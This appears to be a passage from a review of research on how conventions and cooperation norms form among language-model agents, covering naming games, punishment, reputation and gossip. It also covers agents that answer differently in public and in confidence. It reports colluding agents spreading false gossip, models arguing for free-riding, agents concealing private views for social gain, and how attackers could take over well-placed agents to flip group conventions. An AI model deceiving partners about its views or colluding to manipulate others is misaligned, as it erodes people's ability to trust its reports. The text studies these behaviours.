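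One study used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. Single Llama agents, for instance, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome also depended on the model. Groups on QwQ and Phi-4 mostly settled on "her", and those on GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents on all four had nearly identical tendencies.

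The larger the group, the more often the same word became the convention. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose that word. Two agents were enough when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but it took about 10,000 when QwQ chose between "Black" and "White".

Simple averaging explains part of this. If each agent independently says M 56.3% of the time, M will have the majority in 62% of groups of five, 74% of groups of 25 and practically all groups of 1,001. A lucky start can make the weaker word win in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and the word the model favours wins. Some large Llama groups never agreed, because neither "old" nor "young" could hold a stable majority.

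City St George's, the London university where Flint works, stresses that the bias is a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what they settle on as a group, not a departure from human values. A group that settles on "his" has not formed a view about men, but the finding shows that tests of one agent, or of one group size, can miss how a larger group will behave.

Group size may have different effects when agents hold opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents on three models followed a majority in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, this tendency stayed level or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink.

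The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed simulated agents of the same kind on networks. The winning word was usually, but not always, the same as in groups where any agent could meet any other. When GPT-4o agents could meet anyone, "she" beat "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won in 71% of groups of 1,000 and in all groups of 100,000.

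Several conventions can also coexist in one network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 games with 16 agents, each connected to three others. Agents with longer memories took longer to settle in decentralised networks. They settled faster in centralised ones, but often into clusters that used different names.

### How a minority overturns a convention

Once a group had agreed on a name, Ashery and colleagues added a "committed minority" of agents that always used the other name, whatever their partners said. A small minority only produced some mismatches, but when the minority was above a critical size, the whole group adopted its name.

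A short calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a share *c* of a large group is committed to a new name, and each ordinary agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used. If the new name currently makes up a share *x* of all choices, the chance that at least three of five partners used it is

B(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

and the new name's next share is c + (1 − c)B(x). With 10% committed, the share rises to 11% and stops. With 25% committed, it goes from 25% to 33%, 40%, 49% and 61%, and eventually reaches 100%. The tipping point under this rule is about 17%. Below it, ordinary agents forget the new name about as fast as they encounter it. Above it, converts produce further converts.

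Real agents favour some names over others, so a strong convention takes a larger minority to displace than a weak one. The choice of model also makes a big difference. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the experiment with small open models and ten names instead of two.

| Source | Model | Committed share that overturned the convention |
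|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, weak name | 0% (the group switched by itself) |
| Ashery and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, lowest figure | 2% |
| Ashery and colleagues | Llama-2-70b, highest figure | 67% |
| Bin Tareaf | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B | 20% |
| Bin Tareaf | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | 30% |
| Bin Tareaf | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini | 40% |
| Bin Tareaf | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B | More than 40%, if any |

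In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was between 21% and 25%. The 2% figure is one agent in a group of 48, and the 67% figure is 16 agents out of 24, which is a majority. Bin Tareaf's figures are coarse because each is only the smallest share tested that worked in at least half of the runs. But the spread is too wide to support a single critical size for language-model agents in general.

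Where committed agents sit in a network can matter as much as how many there are. In the most unequal network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median critical size was 16% for committed agents placed at random, 3% for those at the best-connected points, and 35% for those at the least connected. An attacker who could choose which agents to take over would therefore need far fewer than a test on a fully mixed group suggests.

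### Objections to the experiment

One of the two objections that Barrie and Törnberg raise in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) is that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which makes that name more likely to match again. They consider it trivial that agents then keep picking it. The original team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. They also point out that pairs that stick to their first successful name can make wider agreement harder, since different pairs start with different names.

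The later experiments are a better answer to this objection than the reply is. In the version Flint and colleagues describe, agents forget their oldest round, whether or not it was a match, and conventions still form. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents had the same kind of memory. Agents can therefore reach agreement without cutting down the list, though cutting it down may speed up the process.

Barrie and Törnberg mainly object that the models may have learned this kind of game from their training data and may be reproducing the expected outcome. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful name as the best move. In reply, the original team asked models how many opponents they had, and every answer was "one". An agent that believes it has a single partner is not reproducing a learned account of how a population reaches agreement.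 Such an account also doesn't specify which letter should win, or why a committed minority should be able to displace it.

Prior knowledge can therefore explain why agents try to match but not the whole course of the game, though it may explain more than it seems to. When Bin Tareaf showed every agent the same list in the same order, groups on five models matched in each of their first 20 rounds, always on the first name. Nothing had spread from agent to agent, because the agents agreed before most of them had met. When each agent got its own shuffled list, these groups took 75 to 129 pairings to establish a convention. Interaction now played a part, but the groups still settled on the same name as before.

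The age of the models is a weaker objection than it was in 2025, because conventions formed on ten of Bin Tareaf's twelve models and, in the other studies, on GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But none of these models is at the frontier now, and the critical sizes varied too much between older models to predict those for current ones.

A more serious problem is that the prompt told the agents that matching would earn points and that they should maximise their points, even though nobody told them which name to use. Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if agents have only local incentives and no central authority imposes the result. Their experiment meets this reasonable standard, but only the choice of name emerged, not the wish to agree. Anagnou and Salge similarly argue that such experiments can't reveal what agents would treat as important if nobody had given them a score.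 Their example is a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but may also try to help the supplier's agent, with no payoff table to determine how it weighs the two.

Bin Tareaf reversed the payoffs, rewarding agents for choosing different names, and reports that conventions still formed. Bin Tareaf counts this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the agents were coordinating. If agents agree even when agreement loses them points, they are probably following a shared bias of the model rather than adjusting to each other.

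### What would turn a name into a norm

Agents have no duty to use the name their group has settled on. An agent that says Q in a group that says M loses points, but no other agent treats it as having done wrong. The penalty can't serve as blame either, since both players lose 50 points, including the one that kept to the convention. Ordinary agents that keep meeting a committed minority eventually join it instead of resisting.

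Anagnou and Salge use a broader definition of a norm, which includes such an agreement. But they hold that it stops being a norm once groups are so large that the same word always wins, because different groups can no longer settle on different names. They compare this to stock traders' race for faster connections. The traders push each other towards the highest possible speed, and because the race could not have ended anywhere else, speed is not a custom they happened to adopt.

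The naming game falls short of the narrower definition, which requires a shared expectation about what members ought to do. To meet it, agents would need to know who broke the convention, so that they could respond to that agent and not to whoever they met next. They would also need a way to respond, such as a rebuke, a fine or a refusal to play, and would have to use it without being told to. Finally, some agent must have a reason to break the convention, because as long as matching is in everyone's interest, agents will match whether or not they think they should.

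A modified game could test whether a convention has become a norm. Researchers would secretly offer one agent in a group that has settled on the name M a bonus of 200 points whenever it says Q. Against a partner that says M, the agent would then earn 150 points by saying Q and 100 by saying M. In half of the runs, the others can see who said Q and can give up some of their own points to fine that agent. In the rest, they can't respond. If M is only a convention, the agent should say Q in both conditions, and the others should either put up with it or switch. If M has become a norm, the others should fine the agent, and it should return to M despite the bonus. Groups that settled on Q should defend it in the same way. Researchers would have to judge the result by the names that agents choose, because Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may apologise, promise to change and carry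 on as before.

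## What keeps agents cooperating once a norm exists?

Cooperation is harder to sustain than a convention such as a shared name for an object, because an agent often does best when everyone else cooperates and it doesn't. A norm of cooperation lasts only if something offsets that gain, such as retaliation, a fine or a bad reputation.

### One meeting and many

Several of the experiments below use the same version of the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives an agent's points for each combination of choices.

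| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent that defects gets 5 points instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. Defecting is therefore better in a single meeting whatever the partner does, but two agents that both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

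Now suppose that after every meeting there is a chance *w* that the same two agents meet again. The partner cooperates until the agent first defects, and from then on it always defects. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

If it defects now, it gets 5 points once and at most 1 point in each later meeting, which comes to 5 + w / (1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if

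3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least one half. At one half, cooperating and defecting are each worth 6 points. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14.

Permanent retaliation needs little memory. An agent only has to recognise its partner and have a note in its prompt of whether that partner has ever defected. But a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. The "memory curse" in agents with long records is a milder form of the same problem.

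The calculation shows that cooperation can last, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Two agents that always defect have no reason to change either. Cooperation also breaks down if both agents know which meeting is the last. Neither can retaliate after that meeting, so both defect in it. Because cooperating in the meeting before can't prevent this, they defect there too, and so on back to the first.

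In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play ten rounds of a public goods game. The models contributed more when the prompt described the game as indefinite than when it described it as finite, as game theory predicts. But they did not defect in the final round, even when the prompt told them it was the last. Their contributions stayed level or rose over the game, whereas people's usually fall. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working it out from their position in the game.

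### Who pays for punishment?

Agents can also make defection unprofitable by giving up some of their own resources to punish it. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami ran an early experiment with this option in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024). They gave seven GPT-4 agents a test worth about 50 points and the option of cheating for about 30 more. The harness announced who had cheated, and any agent could then spend 20 points during a discussion to take 90 from another. With these values, cheating raises an agent's expected score if the chance of one such punishment is below a third.

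The punisher loses 20 points and gets nothing back, so each agent would rather leave punishing to someone else. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a solution he called a metanorm, under which the group also punishes members who let cheating pass. In this game, if a bystander's chance of being fined for doing nothing was above 20/90, or 22%, it would save points on average by punishing. Agents would have to remember who broke the rule and who let the cheating pass.

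Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten games in which the prompts made every agent bold and vengeful. In two of them, nearly everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that they were disrupting order. The researchers count this as a kind of metanorm, although it protected the cheats. This fits an older theoretical result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, which Anagnou and Salge draw on, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it is good for the group.

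The prompts set how vengeful the agents are, so these games can't show whether agents would choose on their own to punish. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs across three environments in which agents drew up their own rules. They proposed plenty of penalties, all to be imposed by an overseer or the simulation. No group proposed that members spend their own resources to punish each other, although in one environment spending a single token would have taken three from the target. An evolutionary search for good rules did find this kind of punishment.

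The option to punish does not guarantee cooperation either. Anagnou and Salge describe a donation game by Vallinder and Hughes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher for it, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of public goods games with costly sanctions. Conventional models contributed 69–94% of the time or of their means, depending on the model, while reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before answering) contributed 27–63% and sometimes argued explicitly for free-riding.

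### Fishing from a shared lake

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines punishment with imitation and voting. The agents fish from a shared lake and aren't told in their prompts how catches affect later payoffs. Each round has four steps.

1. Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing, and then eats a fixed amount.
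2. It sees what a few randomly chosen peers did and how they fared, and may pay to punish one of them.
3. It can change its approach in light of which peers did well.
4. The agents each propose a rule for the group and vote on the proposals. The winning text goes into everyone's prompt for the next round.

Agents don't have to remember the norm, because the harness repeats it to them in the last step, but they need some record of what their peers did.

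The researchers varied how fast the fish recover and whether agents began with altruistic beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible. The growth rate was 0.2 in the scarce lake and 0.6 in the rich one. If a lake can hold 100 fish and has 50 left, it gains 5 fish in the next round at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one. Ten agents that each take one fish per round would slowly empty the scarce lake but not the rich one.

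A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. The researchers ran seven models ten times in each condition.

| | Altruistic start | Selfish start |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce lake | Larger models last longer, smaller ones collapse early | Larger models collapse sooner, smaller ones collapse early |
| Rich lake | Smaller models sometimes catch too little and starve | Smaller models often last longer, DeepSeek-R1 often reaches round 50 |

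In the rich lake, groups on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting beliefs. Groups on DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than those on any other model. They changed their fishing targets early and later raised them cautiously, whereas GPT-4o groups hardly changed theirs. Some agents in the rich lake cooperated by agreeing to fish very little but starved, so restraint was not always the best norm.

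Gupta and colleagues also tested groups without voting, without information about successful peers, or without both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups with only the information lasted 18, and groups with only voting lasted 27, or 38 if they had started selfish. Voting, which gave every agent an explicit rule to read, therefore helped more than imitation did.

The study offers less evidence about punishment. When Gupta and colleagues switched it off halfway through some runs, cooperation fell quickly, but the agents in those runs were simple programs that followed fixed formulas. The researchers report no such test with language models, so we can't tell how much of the survival in the table depended on punishment.

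### Reputation among acquaintances

An agent gives up less by refusing to deal with a cheat than by fining one, but it needs to know whom to avoid. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system for storing that knowledge. After each encounter, an agent writes or updates an entry with its partner's name and role, the setting, a description in words and a score from −1 to 1. The agent keeps a similar entry about how others probably see it. It then decides whether to stay connected to the partner for future dealings.

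Agents can also gossip about a partner to a listener of their choice. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip was unreliable, then updates its entry on that partner.

Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini used the system in three settings. In the first, they played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the second, they decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme. In the third, an agent entrusted with an investment could keep more than it had promised. The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

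| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Storing reputations has a very large effect on cooperation, and in the prisoner's dilemma the effect was similar on Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten of the twenty agents were told that they were self-interested and ten that they were altruistic. Without stored reputations, even most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating by the end. When reputations were stored, many of the self-interested agents must have cooperated despite their description, unless they played less often. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut off the others, so some of the increase in cooperation could come from a change in which agents played each other.

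The agents' wish for a good name came partly from their prompts, though, in which the researchers told them to judge reputations by trustworthiness, competence and willingness to help. The researchers had therefore already decided that cooperation was good, and the agents had to work out how to act on that standard.

Removing gossip made little difference here, probably because agents could meet the same partners again and rely on their own entries. Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive, and concluded that agents, unlike people, prefer to share good news. But 85% of the agents there were joining the scheme, so most of the news they could share was good.

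### Gossip among strangers

Gossip matters more when no two agents meet twice. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests this with a donation game in which a donor can give up *c* points so that a recipient gains a larger number, *b*. Agents alternate between the two roles, with a new partner each time. An agent that gives now loses *c* points, but gains *b* in the next round if its good reputation earns it a donation. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 4, γ must be at least 1/4.

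This only works if the next donor finds out what happened. In the experiment, the recipient sent a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from approving to strongly critical. Every agent received these messages and a record of its own experience. The agents were told to maximise their own long-term gain, and the game had no announced end.

| Model | Gave without gossip | Gave with gossip |
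|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

When the prompt announced a last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, but some chat models kept giving. The reasoning models cooperated roughly when it was in their interest, which makes them look less selfish than the public goods results suggest. They were also more likely to criticise defectors, while chat models tended to comment neutrally. However, the games were short (the reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor), so the results show that gossip can start cooperation but not that it sustains it for long.

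Agents that believe everything they hear are easy to manipulate. The researchers added two colluders who gave nothing, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the messages with their own experience and gave less to agents that kept defecting. To make this comparison, agents must remember both what others reported and what they saw themselves.

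A message also has to convey more than whether someone helped. Suppose Vera refuses to help Otto, who has cheated several others. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, any refusal damages the donor's reputation, so Vera's reputation falls even though Otto is a cheat. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains the alternative, in which the judgement also depends on the recipient's reputation, so Vera's refusal counts as justified. Theorists have identified eight such rules, the "leading eight", that can sustain cooperation. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), all eight are stable above the same threshold, c/b, when agents can always see each other's reputations.

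These rules need more memory, since anyone judging Vera must know what Otto's reputation was when she refused. Messages in ordinary language can include that context. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* replaced them with a 1 or a 0, and cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt explained which one meant "good". Several models did worse even with that explanation.

Groups complicate the judgement further. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) derives a rule for games with many players, which is to help only if every member has a good reputation. When language models had more information about the other players, they became more willing to refuse help as a punishment, but they didn't follow the whole rule.

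### Generous and extortionate partners

Agents that cooperate at high rates may still be unable to deal with cheats, so *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured what changes an agent's behaviour. It tested five small open models, two instruction-tuned and three trained for reasoning, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

Each model played 30-round games against scripted opponents to test direct reciprocity. Generous opponents always cooperate after the model has cooperated and sometimes forgive a defection. Extortionate opponents cooperate just often enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile, but take most of the gains. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and how much more often it cooperated after mutual cooperation than after being exploited.

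| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | After cooperation minus after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +53 | +93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +33 | +47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +2 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +7 | +14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant, because they barely retaliate. Llama even cooperated more after a betrayal. But the two types overlap, since Olmo reacted less than Gemma did.

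Passive compliance also made some sense here. The published settings imply that an agent that always cooperates with the harshest extortioner averages about 1.9 points a round, compared with about 1 for an agent that always defects. The deal is still unfair, because the extortioner earns about 3.7 from the compliant agent. But retaliation makes sense only if it might change the partner's behaviour, and these opponents followed a fixed script.

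The reasoning models had a different weakness. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B repeatedly estimated the chance that its opponent would cooperate, compared the expected points for a single round and chose to defect, even though the game lasted 30 rounds. Against the most generous opponent, steady defection earns about 2.2 points a round, while steady cooperation earns 3. Adding a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the best total raised Qwen's first score in the table from 53 to 80, but did almost nothing for Llama. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can reciprocate but don't look far enough ahead. For this test, the evidence comes from one model, and the added sentence nearly gives away the answer.

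To test indirect reciprocity, the researchers showed each model a stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, and some of the stranger's recent moves, then had it play one round with that stranger. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often.

The prompts also told the model either that future opponents would see its choice or that its choice was anonymous. Publicity raised cooperation by 11.6 points in the reasoning models and 3.9 in the instruction-tuned ones, a much smaller effect than that of the other player's reputation. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score than against those one point below, as if taking advantage of the most trusting partners.

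### Does the norm survive without its supporters?

If agents cooperate because of sanctions, reputations or good examples, they may stop when these disappear. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested this with "anchoring agents", programs that give everything they have to a common pool every round. Groups of ten, with zero, one or two anchors, played ten rounds. The game tripled the pool and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.3 of each token it contributed. Some groups saw each member's contribution, and others saw only the average. Some knew the game would last ten rounds, and others expected it to go on indefinitely.

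Without anchors, the agents typically gave about 55% of their wealth at first, and contributions then fell by around three percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and two reversed it. Making contributions public helped about as much as one anchor. But the effect of good examples may vary by model. In a similar test by Jung and colleagues, two of five agents were instructed to cooperate persistently. The other agents cooperated 9 percentage points more often when they ran on reasoning models, but 10 percentage points less often when they ran on instruction-tuned ones.

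Hu and colleagues argue that their agents cooperated more without becoming more willing to. With two anchors, which always give 100%, agents expected the others to give 5 points less than they did, and then gave about 4 points less than they expected. The researchers take the second gap as a sign of free-riding. But the anchors count among "the others" and raise their average. If the eight ordinary agents each give 60%, the average for an agent's nine companions is 69%, so each ordinary agent gives 9 points less than its companions. That shortfall, which equals the two reported gaps combined, would appear even if the agents had become more generous.

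The transfer test gives better evidence of whether the agents had internalised a norm. After round ten, each agent played one more game with nine "new strangers", no anchors and no history. Earlier exposure to anchors made no significant difference overall to how much the agents gave. The choice of model made a much larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed generous, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings rather than internalised a norm.

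That conclusion may be too strong, because the harness erased nearly everything the agents could have learned before the last game, keeping only a summary of their beliefs. The last game was also a single game with strangers, so defecting had no later consequences, and a person who follows the rules at home might well behave differently in that situation.

For Anagnou and Salge, a norm does not have to be internalised. A regularity that disappears when the rewards and punishments behind it are removed is still a norm, but one that the group has to keep maintaining. Hu and colleagues' agents, however, could not fine or exclude anyone, so their experiment is mostly about the influence of example. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found a related effect in models such as o1-mini and o3-mini, which were selfish by default but became more altruistic when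 a message board showed them their group's social norms.

GPT-4.1 agents that had played in public with two anchors stayed more cooperative among strangers, giving about two tokens more in the final game than the rest of the pattern would predict. This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' account of a "chameleon" effect, which they attribute to a wish for approval and say was confirmed when the model returned to selfishness once nobody was watching. The result is the study's only sign of a norm outlasting the group that taught it, but it comes from just six games and could be chance.

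## Do agents present themselves differently when others can see?

In *SODE*, some models cooperated more when told in the prompt that future opponents would see their choices. An audience might also change what agents say. Researchers can test this by asking an agent the same question twice, once where others will see the answer and once after telling it that they won't.

### Front stage and back stage

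In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman described social life as a series of performances. On the front stage, where people know an audience can see them, they try to make a particular impression. Back stage, out of that audience's sight, they can stop performing. A waiter may be patient with a rude customer in the dining room, then mock them in the kitchen.

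Restaurant staff in the kitchen are out of customers' sight, but they still have an audience in each other. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied how people vary between audiences, using 79 chat logs from 18 people. A language model rated the values, such as achievement or tradition, that each person expressed in each relationship. Using these ratings alone, a classifier matched conversations to the right relationship at twice the odds of chance. Koo and colleagues don't treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others, and we shouldn't assume that an agent's private answers are more authentic than its public ones.

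### What should change when only visibility changes?

Suppose Irena, an agent on a committee, is inclined to oppose a plan that her four colleagues support. Psychologists call it informational conformity if she votes for the plan because she takes their support as evidence that it is good, and normative conformity if she does so to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for stating a preference she doesn't hold because revealing her real one would put her at a disadvantage. Self-presentation is also called impression management.

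| Process | Irena's vote if others see it | Irena's vote if it is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Informational conformity | For | For |
| Normative conformity | For | Against |
| Preference falsification | For | Against |
| Impression management | Whatever would impress this audience | For or against |

A single vote isn't enough to tell normative conformity from preference falsification, and the two often occur together. But preference falsification requires a settled preference that Irena would express if the pressure disappeared, and that pressure can come from one powerful person rather than a group. If people falsify their preferences partly because they think they are alone, we should also expect many to speak up once they learn that others agree.

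Impression management is the broadest of the four. Irena could vote against the plan to look independent, or keep her position and change only her tone.

### Two answers from the same history

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026), two agents with unequal roles, both running on the same model, debated a decision for five rounds. In one scenario, a mid-level manager and a senior leader consider promoting a candidate whom the leader sponsors. In another, an early-career researcher sees reasons to publish quickly, but a senior coauthor wants more experiments first. In the third, a policy director at an environmental group has doubts about a climate bill that the chair of the group's coalition wants to endorse. The prompts contained no instruction to win, persuade or agree.

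The researchers varied what the agents knew about their relationship. In the promotion scenario, the five contexts were as follows.

| Context | What the manager's prompt added |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Past event favouring agreement | The leader's support had secured the manager's own promotion |
| Future event favouring agreement | The leader will soon help to assess the manager for the next level |
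| Past event reinforcing the role | Earlier candidates with strong sponsors had struggled after promotion |
| Future event reinforcing the role | Committee members may face criticism if the candidate fails |

On each turn, the harness asked the agent for a confidential survey, a confidential statement, a public survey and a public statement, in that order. Only the public statement entered the history that both agents could see. Each statement began with one of two labels, such as "promote" or "do not promote". The divergence for agent *i* on turn *t* is

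D_it = d(M_it^otr, M_it^pub)

where M^otr is the off-the-record message, M^pub is the public one and *d* measures how much they differ. For the labels, *d* is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Ten models, three scenarios, five contexts and five repeats make 750 runs. For each model and context, the divergence rate is the average of 75 values (three scenarios, five repeats and five rounds).

The junior agent's two answers differed 2.8% of the time without added context, 0.5% when the context reinforced its role and 39.9% when the context made agreement advantageous. The senior agent's rate stayed below 3% in all three cases. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for the 39.9%, but they calculated it as if all 1,500 answers were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the five answers in each debate share a history and there were only three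 scenarios.

Results also varied greatly between models, which the averages don't show. With a shared history that favoured agreement, the answers differed in 69 of 75 cases (92.0%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 7 of 75 (9.3%) for Claude Opus 4.6. The table converts the published percentages into counts out of 75.

| Model | Answers differed, past event | Answers differed, future event | Agreed with partner in public, future event | Agreed with partner in private, future event |
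|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 68 | 73 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 64 | 53 | 58 | 5 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 40 | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 28 | 6 | 25 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 19 | 7 | 25 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 7 | 27 | 20 |

The context can have a large effect even when the divergence rate is low. On Claude Opus 4.6, the junior agent agreed publicly with its partner in 27 of 75 cases when a future event favoured agreement, compared with one case without added context. But it also agreed privately in 20 cases, so the context had changed both answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no divergence in this context, although a third of its answers sided with the partner.

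The public and private answers also differed in their text, not only in their labels. When the researchers removed the labels and had a classifier compare the remaining text, the average share it judged contradictory rose from 2.1% without added context to 19.4% when agreement was advantageous. In one climate debate, the agent on DeepSeek V3.2 endorsed the bill publicly in all five rounds and rejected it privately in all five. It mentioned the weak enforcement rules both publicly and privately, but in public it treated them as something to fix later and in private as a reason to reject the bill.

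In some private answers, agents gave a social reason for their public one. In the manuscript scenario, an agent on Qwen 3.5 still favoured quick publication but wrote, "I conceded publicly to protect my tenure prospects". Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call this "latent objective emergence", meaning that an agent's stated reasons come to include a social aim that nobody set as a goal. But the prompt could give agents a reason to adopt such an aim. In the climate scenario, one context stated that groups which ignored coalition unity would probably get no funding. Anagnou and Salge's objection to the naming game, that the prompt supplies the stakes, applies here too.

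### Are the private answers more sincere?

The pattern resembles preference falsification, which requires a real preference behind the private answer. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't claim to have found one. They treat the private answer as a second output to compare with the public one, and several features of the experiment support their caution.

Even when the word "confidential" implies that the partner won't see the model's answer, the model is still writing for whoever asked the question. The word also suggests what kind of answer would fit. In novels, memoirs and news reports, people usually go off the record to say something that differs from their official position. A model that has learned from such texts may produce a hidden disagreement because it fits the situation.

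In two of the three scenarios, the prompt also supplied the private opinion. It told the manager that, on documented evidence alone, "your inclination would be to delay the promotion", and it gave the policy director a similar inclination about the climate bill. An agent that privately opposed the promotion could have been repeating its role description. The prompt gave the early-career researcher no such inclination, and that scenario produced the largest divergence overall, so repetition can't explain the whole effect.

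The agent gave its private answer first, but the harness did not add that answer to the history, so the public answer was not a revision of it. The two answers came from separate calls to the model, with different instructions about who would read them. They could therefore differ without the agent having formed an opinion and then concealed it. From the second round on, the agent could also see its earlier public statements when it answered privately. If it remarked that it had conceded in public, it may have made up that explanation afterwards for a position already in the transcript.

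Private answers weren't free of social pressure either, so they don't simply show what agents would think without it. The published agreement rates imply that the junior agent agreed with its partner only in public in about 530 of the roughly 600 divergent cases, and only in private in the other 67 or so. On DeepSeek V3.2 with a future event, 14 of the 16 divergent cases were agreement only in private. In one of these private answers, the agent cited the senior coauthor's influence over tenure as a reason for its "actual view" that the paper should wait.

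The contexts that reinforced each role used the same confidential label and added a similar amount of text about relationships, but public and confidential answers hardly ever differed in them. So neither the label nor the extra text was enough to make the answers differ. Two of these contexts warned that open opposition could harm the agent's standing or relationships, but they also warned of criticism if the decision turned out badly. The social risk of disagreeing therefore seems to have mattered mainly when nothing in the added text favoured standing firm. The controls can't rule out that models are following a familiar story, because only the contexts favouring agreement gave a good motive for hiding an opinion.

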